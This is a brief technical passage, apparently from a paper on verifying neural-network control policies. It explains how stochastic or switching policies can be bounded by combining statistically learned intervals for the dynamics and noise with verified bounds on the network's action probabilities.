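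A policy that samples its action or switches abruptly between actions has no such constant K, because neighbouring states can lead to different actions. One can instead sample each action separately and combine the learned intervals with verified bounds on the network's action probabilities. The network's weights are known exactly, so only the dynamics and the noise need statistical estimates.
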